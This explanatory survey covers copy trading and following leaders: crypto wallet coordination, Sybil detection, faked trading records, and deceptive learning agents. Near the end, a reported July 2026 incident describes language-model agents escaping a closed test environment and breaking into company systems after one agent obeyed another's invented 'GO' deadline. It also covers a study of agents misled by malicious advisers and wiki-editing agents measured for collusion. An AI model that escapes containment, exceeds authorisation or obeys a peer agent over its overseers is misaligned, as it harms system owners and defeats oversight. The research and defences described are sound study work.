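The largest team had 126 wallets and took part in about 5 percent of all launches. Pools reached 20 SOL for 53 percent of its coins, compared with 21 percent of similar coins without a large team. This does not prove that the team raised the price, since it may have had information missing from the blockchain, such as plans to promote a coin on social media.

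Fast buying alone is a poor predictor of what a team will achieve. In one community of 133 fast wallets, only 0.8 percent of the coins reached 20 SOL, compared with 67.5 percent in another community of 38. Luo and colleagues' sniper rule does not distinguish between the two, which may partly explain why they found so little difference between coins with and without snipers.

### Why detection did not help followers

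Knowing about these groups did not make copying them profitable. Gafarov simulated a trader who buys a coin as soon as a known group appears in it. The trader lost between 4 and 11 percent per trade in all 32 combinations of groups, costs and delays, and did no better than someone who bought coins at random. The third member of the 126-wallet team typically buys 4 seconds after a launch. By the time a follower can react, the group's purchases have already raised the price.

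A much cruder method, which links any wallets that have bought at least three of the same coins, also predicted success better. It is useless for identifying teams, because it puts 94 percent of the linked wallets into one group. Gafarov took coins whose pools were still below 20 SOL after a minute and ranked them under each method by how many early buyers belonged to the same group. Of the crude method's top 500 coins, 29 percent later reached 20 SOL, compared with 10 percent for the careful method. The crude count mostly measures how many active traders have bought the coin, which predicts demand whether or not they are working together.

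Evaluations of such methods can easily go wrong. In another simulation, a trader who started with 1 SOL ended with 1.12 SOL when the pool left out the trader's own purchases, and with 0.50 SOL when it included them. Without those purchases, the pool often lacked the money to buy back the trader's tokens, and the simulation dropped the trades it could not complete.

Hindsight can produce similar errors. In a second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, Gafarov (2026) examined ten periods between April 2024 and September 2026. When the simulation chose the teams and the best moments to sell in hindsight, an account starting with 1 SOL made a gain in all eight periods that had a suitable team, finishing with up to 11.32 SOL. It held more than 1 SOL in cash in only five of those periods, because the rest of its value was in unsold tokens.

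The results were less useful when the simulation had to recognise teams from earlier launches. Nine of the 19 teams became identifiable only after their last launch, when there was nothing left to copy. Copying the other 10 made a simulated profit, but the simulation still identified them partly from payments that had not happened yet.

Some published claims of detection have not lasted. *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (2026) reported numerical results that its author has withdrawn until a corrected analysis is ready, as Gafarov notes.

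The same statistical problems arise with AI agents. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research began writing to a small German-language wiki. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much they coordinated. Its first analysis compared cases of agents editing the same page at about the same time with randomised data. The p-value was about 0.0005, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern.

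The researchers then identified four pitfalls in this kind of analysis and demonstrated each on the same data. A low p-value rules out only the particular kind of randomness used in the comparison. Agents with similar tasks might edit the same page at the same time without responding to one another.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Few studies have tested how well detectors work when attackers disguise their behaviour. One of them, *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* by Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), describes a way to find Sybils, which are accounts that one person operates while pretending to be many people. The method does not require information about where the accounts' money came from. The data include 1,764 wallets caught trying to claim several shares of a free token distribution, along with ordinary users and trading bots.

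The method turns each wallet's history into a sequence of symbols. For each transaction, the symbols record the function called, the structure of the computation it set off and the time since the previous transaction. A program then compresses two histories separately and together. If the same script controls both wallets, the second history repeats much of the first and adds little to the size of the combined compressed file.

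The distance between histories x and y is (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)))/max(C(x), C(y)), where C(x) is the compressed size of x. Suppose two histories compress to 400 and 420 bytes separately. The distance is 50/420, or 0.12, if they compress to 450 bytes together, and 0.90 if they compress to 780 bytes together.

Classifying each wallet by its closest match was correct about 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three types. XGBoost, trained on labelled examples, was correct 80 percent of the time.

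Bartnicki and Chudziak then disguised the Sybils. At the highest setting, they changed the timing of half the transactions, swapped half of the neighbouring pairs and added ordinary-looking transactions equal to half the original number. XGBoost, which had found every Sybil before the changes, now found 82 percent. The compression method still found 98 percent, because parts of the shared script remained.

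These figures do not count false alarms, and the changes were random. An adversary who knew about the compression test could give each wallet a different script, leaving less repetition to find. Behaviour also changes without deliberate disguise. The share of correct matches fell from 69 to 62 percent when wallets' later activity was compared with other wallets' earlier activity.

Korolev (2026), in *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale*, comes closer to testing against adversaries that learn. Korolev describes a screening system in commercial use that scores blockchain addresses by how closely their activity resembles that of known criminals. On Ethereum, the system finds 85 percent of the known criminal addresses while flagging 0.1 percent of all addresses. Korolev used reinforcement learning to train eight types of simulated adversary and found that the system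 had a blind spot for the behaviour they produced. Korolev does not claim that training the system against these adversaries improved it.

Detectors can also fail on attackers who are merely new. Gafarov trained a model to predict which fast wallets would join a known team. Its AUC was 0.90 when the test included teams from its training data, but about 0.72 for new teams, partly because it had learned the habits of particular teams. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a similar result for social media from an experiment called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate when language models controlled the bots.

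Attackers can also produce the signs that copiers take for genuine interest. *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026) studied 996,834 pump.fun coins from wallets that had each launched at least 15. Coins whose descriptions used more formulaic promotional phrases received more replies, but their ownership was no more widely spread. Some trading bots use the number of replies to decide what to buy, so an attacker can influence them with text that takes almost no effort to write.

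Hiding the links between wallets can be easy too. Gafarov found that only 35 percent of the wallets in the 126-wallet team received any direct payment during the 88 hours, so the data didn't show how most of them were funded. The team sent 97 percent of its outgoing money to addresses that few other people used. The coins' creators had almost no financial links with the team, no more than the creators of comparable coins had. This fits deliberate concealment, but the owners may have funded the wallets before the 88 hours began, and the creators may have had nothing to do with the team.

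For the same reason, Gafarov does not call any group manipulative. Wallets that act together may belong to one owner or to separate customers of the same trading service. One fast-buying community sent money to 24,418 addresses, which looks more like a service paying its users than one person collecting profits. A copier that avoids every coordinated group will reject some honest traders and still accept a manipulator who uses a single wallet.

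The more a signature costs to avoid, the better it works against an adversary who adapts to it. In the earlier pricing example, a manipulator who buys first pays 11.11 SOL for 100 tokens. If other people buy 200 tokens while the manipulator waits to avoid the timing rules, the same 100 tokens cost 17.86 SOL. So when real buyers arrive quickly, evading the timing rules costs the manipulator money. But a manipulator who launches a coin that nobody else has noticed can wait at no cost, then buy gradually before advertising it to copiers.

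## Whether a genuine record shows competence

A public blockchain already provides much of what Srivastava and He want from signatures, because only someone with a wallet's private key can trade from it and nobody can alter the trades afterwards. A copying agent that checks only a record's origin would therefore accept a wallet that won all ten of its trades. Foster and Young's work on funds gives a reason to doubt that wallet, because real profits need not come from skill. On a blockchain, the profits may even come from other wallets with the same owner.

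### Buying a winning record

Suppose that in the earlier pricing example, the leader's wallet, A, and the copier's wallet, B, belong to the same person. A buys before B and sells before B, so A makes 25 percent and B loses the same 2.78 SOL. The owner loses only the 1 percent fee on each trade, or 0.5 SOL in total.

The owner can repeat this with nine more coins, using a new wallet in B's place each time. For about 5 SOL in fees, A gets a record of ten wins and no losses. Every trade took place at the price shown and has a valid signature. Copiers who look up the other traders of those coins will find ten wallets that each lost money once, which is common among beginners.

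### How many successful coins show signs of manipulation

Mongardini and Mei looked for such methods behind the most successful meme coins. For *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, they collected 34,988 coins in October 2024, nearly all of them on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Solana and Base blockchains. They could follow the prices of 20,327 coins for three months. About a third fell, a third did not trade at all, and a third rose. They then examined the 707 coins that had more than doubled in price.

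They searched for wash trading in two stages. First they flagged days on which a coin's trading volume rose by more than 500 percent but its price moved by less than 5 percent, since a rush of real buyers would normally move the price. Then they checked who had traded on those days, and counted a case as wash trading if it met any of three conditions:

- A trader bought and sold almost the same amount of the coin that day.
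- At least 99 percent of the volume came from traders who both bought and sold.
- The same traders appeared on every day of suspected wash trading in that coin.

This left 1,014 cases in 282 coins, and about half involved a single trader. The first condition alone identified 271 of the coins, but it could also flag an honest day trader who happened to sell everything by evening.

Mongardini and Mei also looked for a cheaper trick that works when a pool holds little money. Suppose a pool contains $100 and 1,000 tokens, so a token costs 10 cents. Spending $100 buys 500 tokens and leaves $200 and 500 tokens in the pool, which raises the price to 40 cents. If the buyer already owned 100,000 tokens, a website that values them at the latest price will now show $40,000 instead of $10,000, even though the pool has only $200 to pay anyone who sells.

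The researchers looked for days on which a coin's price more than doubled although trading volume was tiny or had barely grown. They also required that purchases make up at least 90 percent of the volume and that no more than ten traders take part. They found 72 cases in 40 coins. Purchases totaled $54 in the median case, and in half of the cases they raised the price more than sixfold.

In the published version of the study, 82.89 percent of the 707 coins showed signs of artificial growth. In an earlier version, where the figure was 82.6 percent, the researchers flagged 584 coins. Of these, 311 (44 percent of the 707) showed wash trading or the cheap price trick. The other 273 had only warning signs, most often that ten wallets held more than 30 percent of the supply. Concentrated ownership makes manipulation easier but does not prove that anyone manipulated the price. The researchers did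 not run the same tests on ordinary coins that failed to rise, so it is unclear how much more common these signs are among successful ones.

By March 2025, 60 of the 707 coins had gone through a pump and dump, in which organisers drive up a price and then sell, and two more had lost almost all their value and trading within days. Of these 62 coins, 63 percent had earlier shown wash trading or the price trick, compared with 44 percent of all 707. The published version identifies more than 17,000 addresses that lost over $9.3 million in total, or about $550 each on average.

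Anyone who bought one of these coins early and sold before the collapse has a real profit on their record, whether they manipulated the price or got lucky.

### Which manipulations raise prices

In *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, Ding, Luo and Xu compared the effects of four kinds of bot on 6,000 pump.fun coins, using the same detection rules as Luo and colleagues. Half of the coins launched before Donald Trump's meme coin set off a boom in January 2025, and half afterwards. The researchers weighted the sample to match the platform's mix of failed and successful coins.

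| Bot | Share of coins with the bot | Difference in peak price | Difference in creator's profit per coin | Difference in other traders' profit per coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle bot | 24% | +12% | +$161 | −$1.48 |
| Sniper bot | 84% | +5% | −$54 | −$0.05 |
| Bump bot | 4% | +72% | +$432 | +$1.90 |
| Comment bot | 26% | +28% | +$6 | +$0.02 |

The table compares coins that had each bot with coins that did not. The differences in peak price are also adjusted for the other three bots. These differences are largest for bump and comment bots, though the bots' owners may prefer coins that are already rising.

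To find out which came first, Ding and colleagues counted each coin's traders minute by minute for half an hour before and after a bot first appeared, and compared the counts with those for coins of the same age that never had the bot. The number of traders rose by 98 percent after a bump bot appeared and by 116 percent after a comment bot did. This is good evidence that false activity attracts people, although an owner who is about to advertise a coin might start the bot at the same moment. The researchers did not repeat the test for prices, but on a bonding curve extra buyers should push the price up, at least for a while.

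Bundle and sniper bots mainly affect who gets the cheap coins. Creators earned an average of $104 per coin without a bundle bot and $265 with one. Snipers compete with creators for the same early purchases. Creators earned $187 when nobody sniped their coin and $132 when somebody did, although this difference is only weakly significant.

Bump bots were the most profitable for creators, before subtracting the cost of running them. Other traders lost an average of $6.37 per coin without a bump bot and $4.47 with one. Ding and colleagues suggest that with a bump bot, the creator's profit comes from more people, so each pays a smaller share.

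### Profits that copiers cannot share

Ding and colleagues calculated a t-statistic for each of about 2,450 randomly chosen traders, using the returns on every coin the trader had bought. For 182 traders, it was above 2.65. If the returns met the assumptions of the t-test, luck alone would produce only about 12 such records, so most of the 182 probably had a real advantage.

Some of the traders with the best records had the advantage of getting in first. Nineteen percent had created at least one coin and 16 percent had sniped one, compared with 4.4 and 3.3 percent of traders with average records. In coins that never grew large, they were often the ones who started the sell-off. A creator can earn such profits repeatedly, and the t-statistic will correctly show that they are not luck. But the profits come from later buyers, as Gafarov notes, and anyone who copies the creator becomes a later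 buyer.

At least 118 of the 182 had neither created nor sniped a coin. The traders with the best records also tended to choose coins with fewer bots, so some of them may have judgement worth copying.

An imitation penalty can arise outside bonding curves too, even when the leader is honest. Suppose a betting market has 100 shares for sale at 50 cents and another 100 at 55 cents, and each share pays $1 if an event happens. A skilled trader correctly estimates the chance at 53 percent and buys all the cheaper shares, for an average gain of 3 cents each. A copier then has to pay 55 cents and loses an average of 2 cents per share.

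*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), a study of successful traders on prediction markets, shows that a follower can never pay less than the leader if the offers stay the same. Offers in a live market change constantly, so a follower sometimes gets a better price. In the study's ten-day test in October 2026, simulated copying gained about $44, while copying with real money lost about $3. The 18 trades completed both in simulation and with real money lost a total of about $3.20 each way, so the simulated profit came from other trades. The test is too small to show whether copying pays in general.

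### An experiment with honest records

Regulated copy trading makes some kinds of fabrication harder. A broker checks its customers' identities, carries out their orders and keeps the records, so a leader cannot invent a trade or easily pose as ten different people. But copiers still have to interpret the records. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, studied how people interpret them when every record is genuine.

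At Heidelberg University, 176 participants chose among four imaginary assets. Each asset started at 100 and lasted for 40 periods, and participants could sell at any time. Two could crash, after which they stayed at 50. Everyone knew the odds and could run as many simulations as they liked before choosing. The last column of the table follows from the odds, assuming the participant never sells early.

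| Asset | Equally likely price changes each period | Chance of a crash each period | Average final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 100 |
| B | up 5% or down 4% | none | 122 |
| C | up 5.5% or down 3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | up 10% or down 3% | 4% | 118 |

Asset D is a poor choice for almost everyone. It has only a 19.5 percent chance of getting through all 40 periods without a crash, and its average final value is lower than that of B or C. But the lucky few who avoid a crash can earn far more than anyone else, so owners of D will tend to top a list ranked by profit.

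Everyone played twice. A group of 80 simply repeated the task. Before their second round, another 48 people saw a list of the first group's first-round choices and earnings, ranked by profit. A third group, also of 48, saw the same list with a button for copying anyone on it. Those who pressed it received whatever the person they copied had earned in the second round.

In the second round, 32.5 percent of the people without a list chose asset D, compared with 48 percent of those who saw the list. In the group with the button, 65 percent either chose D or copied someone who had chosen it in the first round. An earlier test of risk attitudes suggested that only one of those 48 people should have wanted D.

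Of the 17 people who used the button, 12 copied the top earner and 15 copied someone who had chosen D. Cautious people were somewhat more likely to copy, although this result is statistically weak. Almost a third of the group with the button looked only at the five highest earners, so they never saw how badly D could turn out.

The published version of the experiment (2020) concludes that the button increased risk-taking beyond the effect of the list. The evidence for the list's effect is stronger. The difference between the two groups that saw the list was eight people out of 48, which could be due to chance. The participants were playing for small sums, about €12 on average.

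The people on the list had nothing to gain from attracting copiers, so this experiment isolates the effect of luck. The copiers did well by chance. The top earner switched to the safer asset B in the second round and made a good profit, which helped give the group with the button the highest average earnings. Most copiers had chosen this person because one strategy had succeeded, and then profited from a different one. IOSCO lists such unannounced changes among its risks, and they can just as easily lower copiers' earnings.

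Real platforms may make these problems worse. Investors there do not know the true odds and may be more inclined to believe that a leader has skill. They also tend to copy the same few leaders. When Apesteguia and colleagues collected data from eToro, a large copy-trading platform, in May 2018, only about 1 percent of the ranked traders had any copiers. The top 5 percent of those leaders accounted for 93 percent of all copying. eToro also paid popular leaders up to 2 percent a year of the money invested in copying them, which gave them the same reason to hide risks that hedge fund managers have.

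### Whether successful leaders stay successful

Copying past winners makes sense only if they keep winning. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) examined the trades of 164,634 eToro users, mostly in currencies, between April and October 2013, and found that a trader's past returns did not predict later ones. Popularity changed slowly and had little to do with results. The correlation between a trader's return over the last 30 days and their number of copiers averaged 0.11.

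People who copied others lost 0.61 percent on the average copied trade, but only 0.07 percent on the average trade they chose themselves. Those who never copied anyone roughly broke even. Copiers mostly chose popular traders rather than those with the best recent returns, so these losses do not directly measure the cost of copying the traders at the top of a profit ranking.

Some results suggest that recent performance may still be useful. Users who frequently changed leaders did better than those who stayed with the same ones, though they may have been more attentive traders in general. In a simulation, copiers did better when they gave more weight to recent returns, but the simulation assumed that good and bad spells last for a while.

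*To follow or not to follow* (Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) tested different ways of choosing leaders on social trading platforms. Picking those with the highest accumulated returns led to large losses. Taking account of the Sharpe ratio, which divides a trader's average excess return by its volatility, improved the results. But only more sophisticated strategies made money. The ratio penalises leaders whose results swing widely, but not those who mimic skill by selling options.

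There is also evidence that some ordinary investors have lasting skill. CXO Advisory, a website that summarises financial research, describes a study of 115,856 accounts at a large discount broker between 1990 and 1996. After adjustment for risk, the trades of the most successful tenth of investors outperformed by 0.12 to 0.15 percent a day over the following week, while those of the least successful tenth underperformed by almost as much.

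A strategy of buying what the successful investors bought and betting against what the unsuccessful ones bought earned an extra 0.05 percent a day, or 13.7 percent a year. Each position lasted a week and gained about 0.25 percent, so trading costs above that would have wiped out the profit. Unlike leaders on a copy-trading platform, these investors were not competing for followers, so they had no reason to take large risks to reach the top of a ranking. But they also traded different assets in a different period, so the comparison cannot show whether public rankings make records less reliable.

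### Honest accounts that collapse

A genuine record can also hide how much risk a trader is taking. Peng (2026) reports in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* that regulators have repeatedly warned that followers see a leader's return and rank but not the risks behind them. Peng followed 10,395 accounts from the public leaderboard of Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where people trade with borrowed money and anyone can look up an account's recent trades. The study covered eleven months from June 2025, and each account had held at least $25,000 at some point before it began.

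Peng counted an account as blown up if it fell by more than 70 percent and did not recover within 30 days, and if trading losses caused at least half of the fall. The last condition mattered because 65 percent of the apparent collapses turned out to be withdrawals. About one in four accounts (2,621) blew up, not counting three days when the whole market crashed.

Of the 2,477 collapses with enough data, 69 percent showed none of the gradual warning signs Peng looked for, such as more borrowing than usual or fewer orders to limit losses. Only 9 percent showed such a change before the account began to lose money. Some of the traders had always been reckless and had been lucky until the collapse, so there was no change to detect.

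Peng selected accounts by size instead of past returns, and some of them may have had no copiers, so these figures do not describe popular leaders in particular. The figures also do not suggest that the traders deceived anyone. An honest trader can ruin followers with a single oversized bet, and checking for fabrication beforehand would reveal nothing wrong.

### What verification can and cannot establish

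Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each have ten winning trades out of ten. Ana faked her record by trading against her own wallets. Ben guessed, and was the luckiest of about a thousand people who did the same. Carla bets only on very likely events, like the trader in the earlier example who bought contracts at 95 cents.

Only Ana has fabricated anything. A platform that knows who owns each account can stop her from trading with herself, or at least remove those trades from her record. It can also stop one person from opening a thousand accounts and advertising the luckiest.

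Verifying Ben's account only confirms that he made ten correct guesses. To judge how likely it is that he was just lucky, a copier would also need to know how many other people tried guessing, including those who lost their money and left, and a platform could publish that number.

Carla's account is also genuine, but a copier couldn't judge her ability without seeing the prices she paid and how much she could lose. Verification helps only if it covers her open positions as well as her past profits.

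Ana can still get around checks that cover only one company. She could open accounts with two brokers, use one to bet that a currency will rise and the other to bet that it will fall, and advertise whichever account wins. Both brokers would have verified her identity and recorded her trades correctly. Someone would have to compare their records to notice the trick.

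## Whether a copier finds out in time

Checking records doesn't remove every bad leader, so a copier may discover some only by following them. The blocking rule of Vial and colleagues works well for a copier that makes thousands of small decisions and sees the result of each. Other copiers get their results late or never, or lose too much on the first mistake.

### Learning to follow an expert

In 2021, Ndousse and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning agents would learn to follow experts without being told to. Their main task, Goal Cycle, uses a 13 by 13 grid with three goal tiles that look the same. An agent earns 1 point for the first goal it reaches and 1 more for each later goal it visits in the right order. It loses 1.5 points each time it visits a wrong goal. Nothing on the grid shows the order, so at least one agent has to discover it again in every episode.

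Three goals allow only two orders, so a guess after the first goal has an even chance of earning 1 point or losing 1.5, an average loss of 0.25. A skilled agent can accept that loss because it then knows the order and can earn a point at every later goal. A beginner keeps making mistakes and loses points on most routes. Every agent that trained alone ended up stopping after one goal, with a total of 1 point.

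The researchers produced experts by gradually raising the penalty from a small starting value. They then put two of these experts on the grid with a novice that could see only nearby squares. Each agent turned from red towards blue as it collected rewards and lost that gain when it incurred a penalty, which gave the novice a prestige cue. By the published formula, one reward makes an agent 73 percent blue and three in quick succession make it about 95 percent blue.

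Novices with a standard learning algorithm still stopped at the first goal. The algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour in proportion to the reward it receives, so a novice learns nothing from watching an expert do something useful if the novice itself earns no reward in that episode. Ndousse and colleagues therefore added a prediction loss, which trained the novice's network to reduce its average error in predicting what the novice would see next. Experts often appear in the novice's view, so predicting well requires learning how they move.

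The novice chooses actions to earn its own reward, and the prediction loss does not reward it for imitating anyone. If following another agent brings low rewards, the novice can learn to stop.

With the prediction loss, some of the five training runs failed completely, but most produced novices that did better than the experts. These novices waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties, then followed it through them in the right order. With less skilled experts, the novices beat the experts in only one run in five, but they still did better than agents that had trained alone.

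The researchers also followed one successful novice as its training continued. After about 500,000 episodes, it depended on the experts and no longer explored without them. When the researchers instead removed the experts from 75 percent of its later episodes, it could still both follow experts and explore alone. Practicing alone might also help a copier detect deception, because it would have its own results to compare with its leader's.

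### What a forged colour would do

The environment calculated the colours from actual rewards, so they were always accurate. In one test, the researchers added two agents that moved at random, and the novices still did better than the comparison agents. But an agent that moves at random isn't trying to mislead anyone, and it earns few rewards, so its colour helps to identify it.

A hostile agent with a forged colour could stay bright blue while visiting the goals in the wrong order. A novice that followed it would lose 1.5 points at the second goal. With three goals, that one penalty reveals the right order, so a novice that reacted at once would lose little. With four goals, six orders are possible, and the penalty rules out only two.

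These novices probably would not react at once. Their network's weights changed only after each batch of 128 episodes. The network's memory, which lasts through an episode, could in principle allow a faster reaction, but only if training had made that reaction useful. Novices that have met only agents whose colours were accurate have had no reason to learn to distrust a blue one. When Ndousse and colleagues tested their agents in new environments, they froze the weights, so an agent deceived there could not have corrected its habits. The claim that a learner can stop following a bad leader therefore applies mainly to learners that are still in training or that met deceivers during training.

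Chelărescu points out that the experiment also assumes experts and novices want the same thing. An expert with other aims could deliberately demonstrate behaviour that harms whoever copies it. In Goal Cycle this would hurt the expert too, because an expert that leads a follower to the wrong goal loses the same 1.5 points and its blue colour. A leader with a forged colour loses the points but keeps its prestige.

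### Peers that score one another's advice

In *Peer Learning* (2023), Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues directly tested a hostile adviser. Several agents learn the same task, each in its own copy of the environment. Before each move, an agent asks the others what they would do in its situation, then chooses among their suggestions and its own. It is more likely to pick a suggestion from a peer it trusts, but it sometimes tries other suggestions, less often as training goes on.

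After following a peer's advice, the agent rates the result. The rating is the reward the agent just received plus its own estimate of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The peer's new trust value is 1 percent of the old value plus 99 percent of this rating.

Trust therefore depends almost entirely on the latest advice. If a peer whose trust is 1 gives advice rated 0, its trust falls to 0.01. One good suggestion rated 1 then brings it back to 0.99. A good record gives almost no protection to a peer that starts lying, but a liar can also recover after a single honest answer. Vial and colleagues' rule would ignore that liar for a long time.

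In the main experiments, each agent combined this trust value with its own estimate of how good the suggested action was and a score from the group's shared leaderboard. It also subtracted what it expected to achieve with its own choice, so a peer got credit only for improving on that choice.

In the test with a hostile peer, each agent started in the middle of a square grid and had to reach a particular point on the border. The hostile peer always suggested moving away from that point. Only reaching the point brought a reward, so an agent that judged advice by immediate rewards could never have told a step in the wrong direction from a step in the right one.

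The agents could tell the advice was bad because they also estimated future rewards. Those estimates are little better than guesses at the start of training, so an agent has to learn something about the task before it can recognise bad advice. The agents came to ignore the hostile peer and still learned faster than an agent on its own.

In another test, two learners shared a group with an expert and a novice that had both stopped learning. The learners soon avoided the novice's advice, and they stopped relying on the expert once they had overtaken it.

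When every peer was honest, the trust scores made little difference. On a grid of 21 by 21 squares, groups that used them averaged 72, compared with 68 for groups that picked suggestions at random and 46 for a single agent. On a larger grid, the groups that picked at random scored 69, compared with 58 for those that used trust scores, although results varied a lot between runs. Most of the benefit in these tests came from sharing suggestions, and the trust scores serve more as protection against a hostile peer.

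The test made it fairly easy for agents to withstand the hostile peer. On an open grid, a step in the wrong direction adds only two moves, one away from the goal and one back. The peer also lied every time and didn't try to earn trust first. Under the 99 percent rule, a peer that alternated between good and bad advice would regain nearly all its trust before each lie. The agents' other two scores might help detect some of those lies, but the shared leaderboard would help only if the peers reported their results honestly.

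### When the outcome never arrives

Agents that share conclusions instead of results can be deceived permanently. Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, in *Deception in Social Learning*, study a network of agents that try to work out which of two hypotheses is true. In each round, every agent does two things:

1. It makes a private observation and updates its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
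2. It averages its belief with those of its neighbours. The average is geometric, so strong claims carry a lot of weight.

Malicious agents follow the same procedure but deliberately misinterpret their observations. They do not know the truth either, so they treat each observation as evidence for the hypothesis it counts against and exaggerate its strength. The honest agents see only that a neighbour disagrees with them.

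Whether the deception works depends on how much influence each agent has and how strong its evidence is. An agent's influence is the share of the network's long-run opinion that comes from it. Ntemos and colleagues multiply each agent's influence by the average strength of the evidence it contributes per round, then add up the results for the malicious agents and for the honest ones. Every belief in the network converges on the falsehood if the malicious agents' total is larger, and on the truth if it is smaller.

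One of their simulations uses observations that point to the true hypothesis 80 percent of the time. An honest agent treats each observation as making one hypothesis four times as likely relative to the other, which is a change of ln 4, or 1.39, on a logarithmic scale. Since 80 percent of observations favour the true hypothesis and 20 percent favour the false one, the evidence for the true hypothesis grows by an average of 0.6 × 1.39, or 0.83, per round. A malicious agent reverses each observation and claims that it makes a hypothesis 199 times as likely, so its evidence for the false hypothesis grows by an average of 0.6 × ln 199, or 3.18, per round. The table applies the same calculation to more reliable observations.

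| Observations that point to the truth | Honest evidence per round | False evidence per round | Influence that malicious agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.83 | 3.18 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.76 | 4.23 | 29% |

The simulated network had 15 agents, four of them malicious. If all had equal influence, the malicious ones would have 27 percent of it, which is enough to mislead the network at 80 percent reliability but not at 90 percent. The simulations on a random network matched this, with the agents settling on the falsehood at 80 percent and the truth at 90 percent.

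The researchers then rearranged the agents into a star, in which each agent communicates only with a central one, and made the central agent malicious. This time the network settled on the falsehood even with 90 percent reliability. If each agent gives equal weight to its own belief and to each neighbour's, the central agent has about 35 percent (15/43) of the influence. A leader that everyone copies is in much the same position.

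Ntemos and colleagues prove that a single malicious agent can always mislead the others in any connected network, whichever hypothesis is true, under three conditions. Its own observations must contain some information, because otherwise it does not know which way to lie. It must also know roughly how fast the honest agents learn, and it must be free to exaggerate as much as it needs to. In the simulations, malicious agents that distorted their observations at random failed to mislead the others.

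More time does not help the honest agents in this simulation, because they give each neighbour a fixed weight and never check its earlier claims against events. They keep making observations, but after 100 rounds the deceived agents were close to certain of the wrong answer. Investors who ask one another whether a company has real customers could be in the same position for years before an outcome settles the question.

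The condition suggests defending the network by limiting how strong a claim any message can make. If malicious agents could claim no more than an honest observation supports, they would need half of the total influence to succeed. Earlier methods discard the most extreme beliefs an agent receives, but they require each agent to have more neighbours than the network has malicious agents.

### Leaders who pay their followers

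Even prompt and accurate rewards can mislead a copier if the leader supplies some of them. Chelărescu illustrates this with Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent that can give others unlimited rewards could reward them for exploring less, and then take most of the apples itself.

Suppose a learner could collect 10 points of apples in a season, and the deceiver gives it 12 points to stay away. The learner's total reward correctly shows that it earns more by obeying. It finds out what it has given up only when the deceiver stops giving it points, and by then it has had no practice at harvesting and the trees may be bare.

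Some designs reduce what a deceiver gains from this kind of bribe. Chelărescu describes an experiment by Lupu and Precup in which the most successful arrangement subtracted each gift from the giver's own reward. The deceiver would then lose 12 points to get 10 points' worth of apples, so it would gain overall only if a short period of gifts led to a longer period of obedience.

A deceiver can also win trust by cooperating and betray it later, like the deceitful advisers that Vial and colleagues consider. Researchers have proposed detecting such agents by testing them repeatedly, assuming that an agent caught cheating once will always be a cheat. But an agent can behave well until the tests end. In a 2021 review, Chelărescu infers these dangers from experiments on cooperation and does not report an attack of this kind.

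### Language models and a single bad tip

Agents built on language models often have to decide whether to follow advice before they have any experience of the adviser. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the board and invented a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

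To measure how easily advice sways such agents, Robinson and colleagues gave six language models three kinds of task:

- In the web task, the agent had to find a safe download of a video game by following links, some of which led to viruses.
- In the shopping task, it had to choose the best of four listings for an item, one of which was a scam.
- In the coding task, it had to choose the one change out of four that safely fixed a security flaw.

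The researchers based the first two tasks on real websites, listings and scams. They wrote the code for the third with the help of a language model, and the agents could not run it.

A separate model, GPT-5, advised the agent at every step. The researchers gave GPT-5 the right answer and instructed it either to help or to mislead the agent. They told the agent only that each suggestion came from an outside adviser.

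Without advice, the six models solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the average by 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1 percent. Malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points. The drop ranged from 27.8 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points on the coding task but 75 on the web task. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

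The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked about it. In a further test, they rated each suggested action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible action). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge advice but trust the adviser too readily to do so, perhaps because their training rewards them for satisfying users. Being asked for a rating may also have made the models think harder than they otherwise would.

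The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed right. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, is a program that keeps the adviser's words away from the decision:

1. One query to the model extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. A separate query rates that action without seeing the advice.
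3. Another query chooses an action as if there were no adviser.
4. The program updates its trust in the adviser according to the rating. If the two actions differ, it takes the recommended one only when its trust is higher than a fixed score for the agent's own ability.

The table shows how many percentage points malicious advice took away in each task, and how many each remedy gave back.

| Task | Number of cases | Loss from malicious advice | Regained with the warning | Regained with the harness |
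|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 50.0 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| Shopping | 10 | 46.1 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Coding | 10 | 25.8 | 0.8 | 22.5 |

Both remedies also made agents ignore good advice. When the adviser was helpful, the warning lowered the success rate by 15.6 points and the harness lowered it by 17.2. The harness protected agents mainly by making them act almost as if they had no adviser. Compared with having no adviser, their success rate with the harness was about 4 points lower when the advice was malicious and about 3 points higher when it was helpful.

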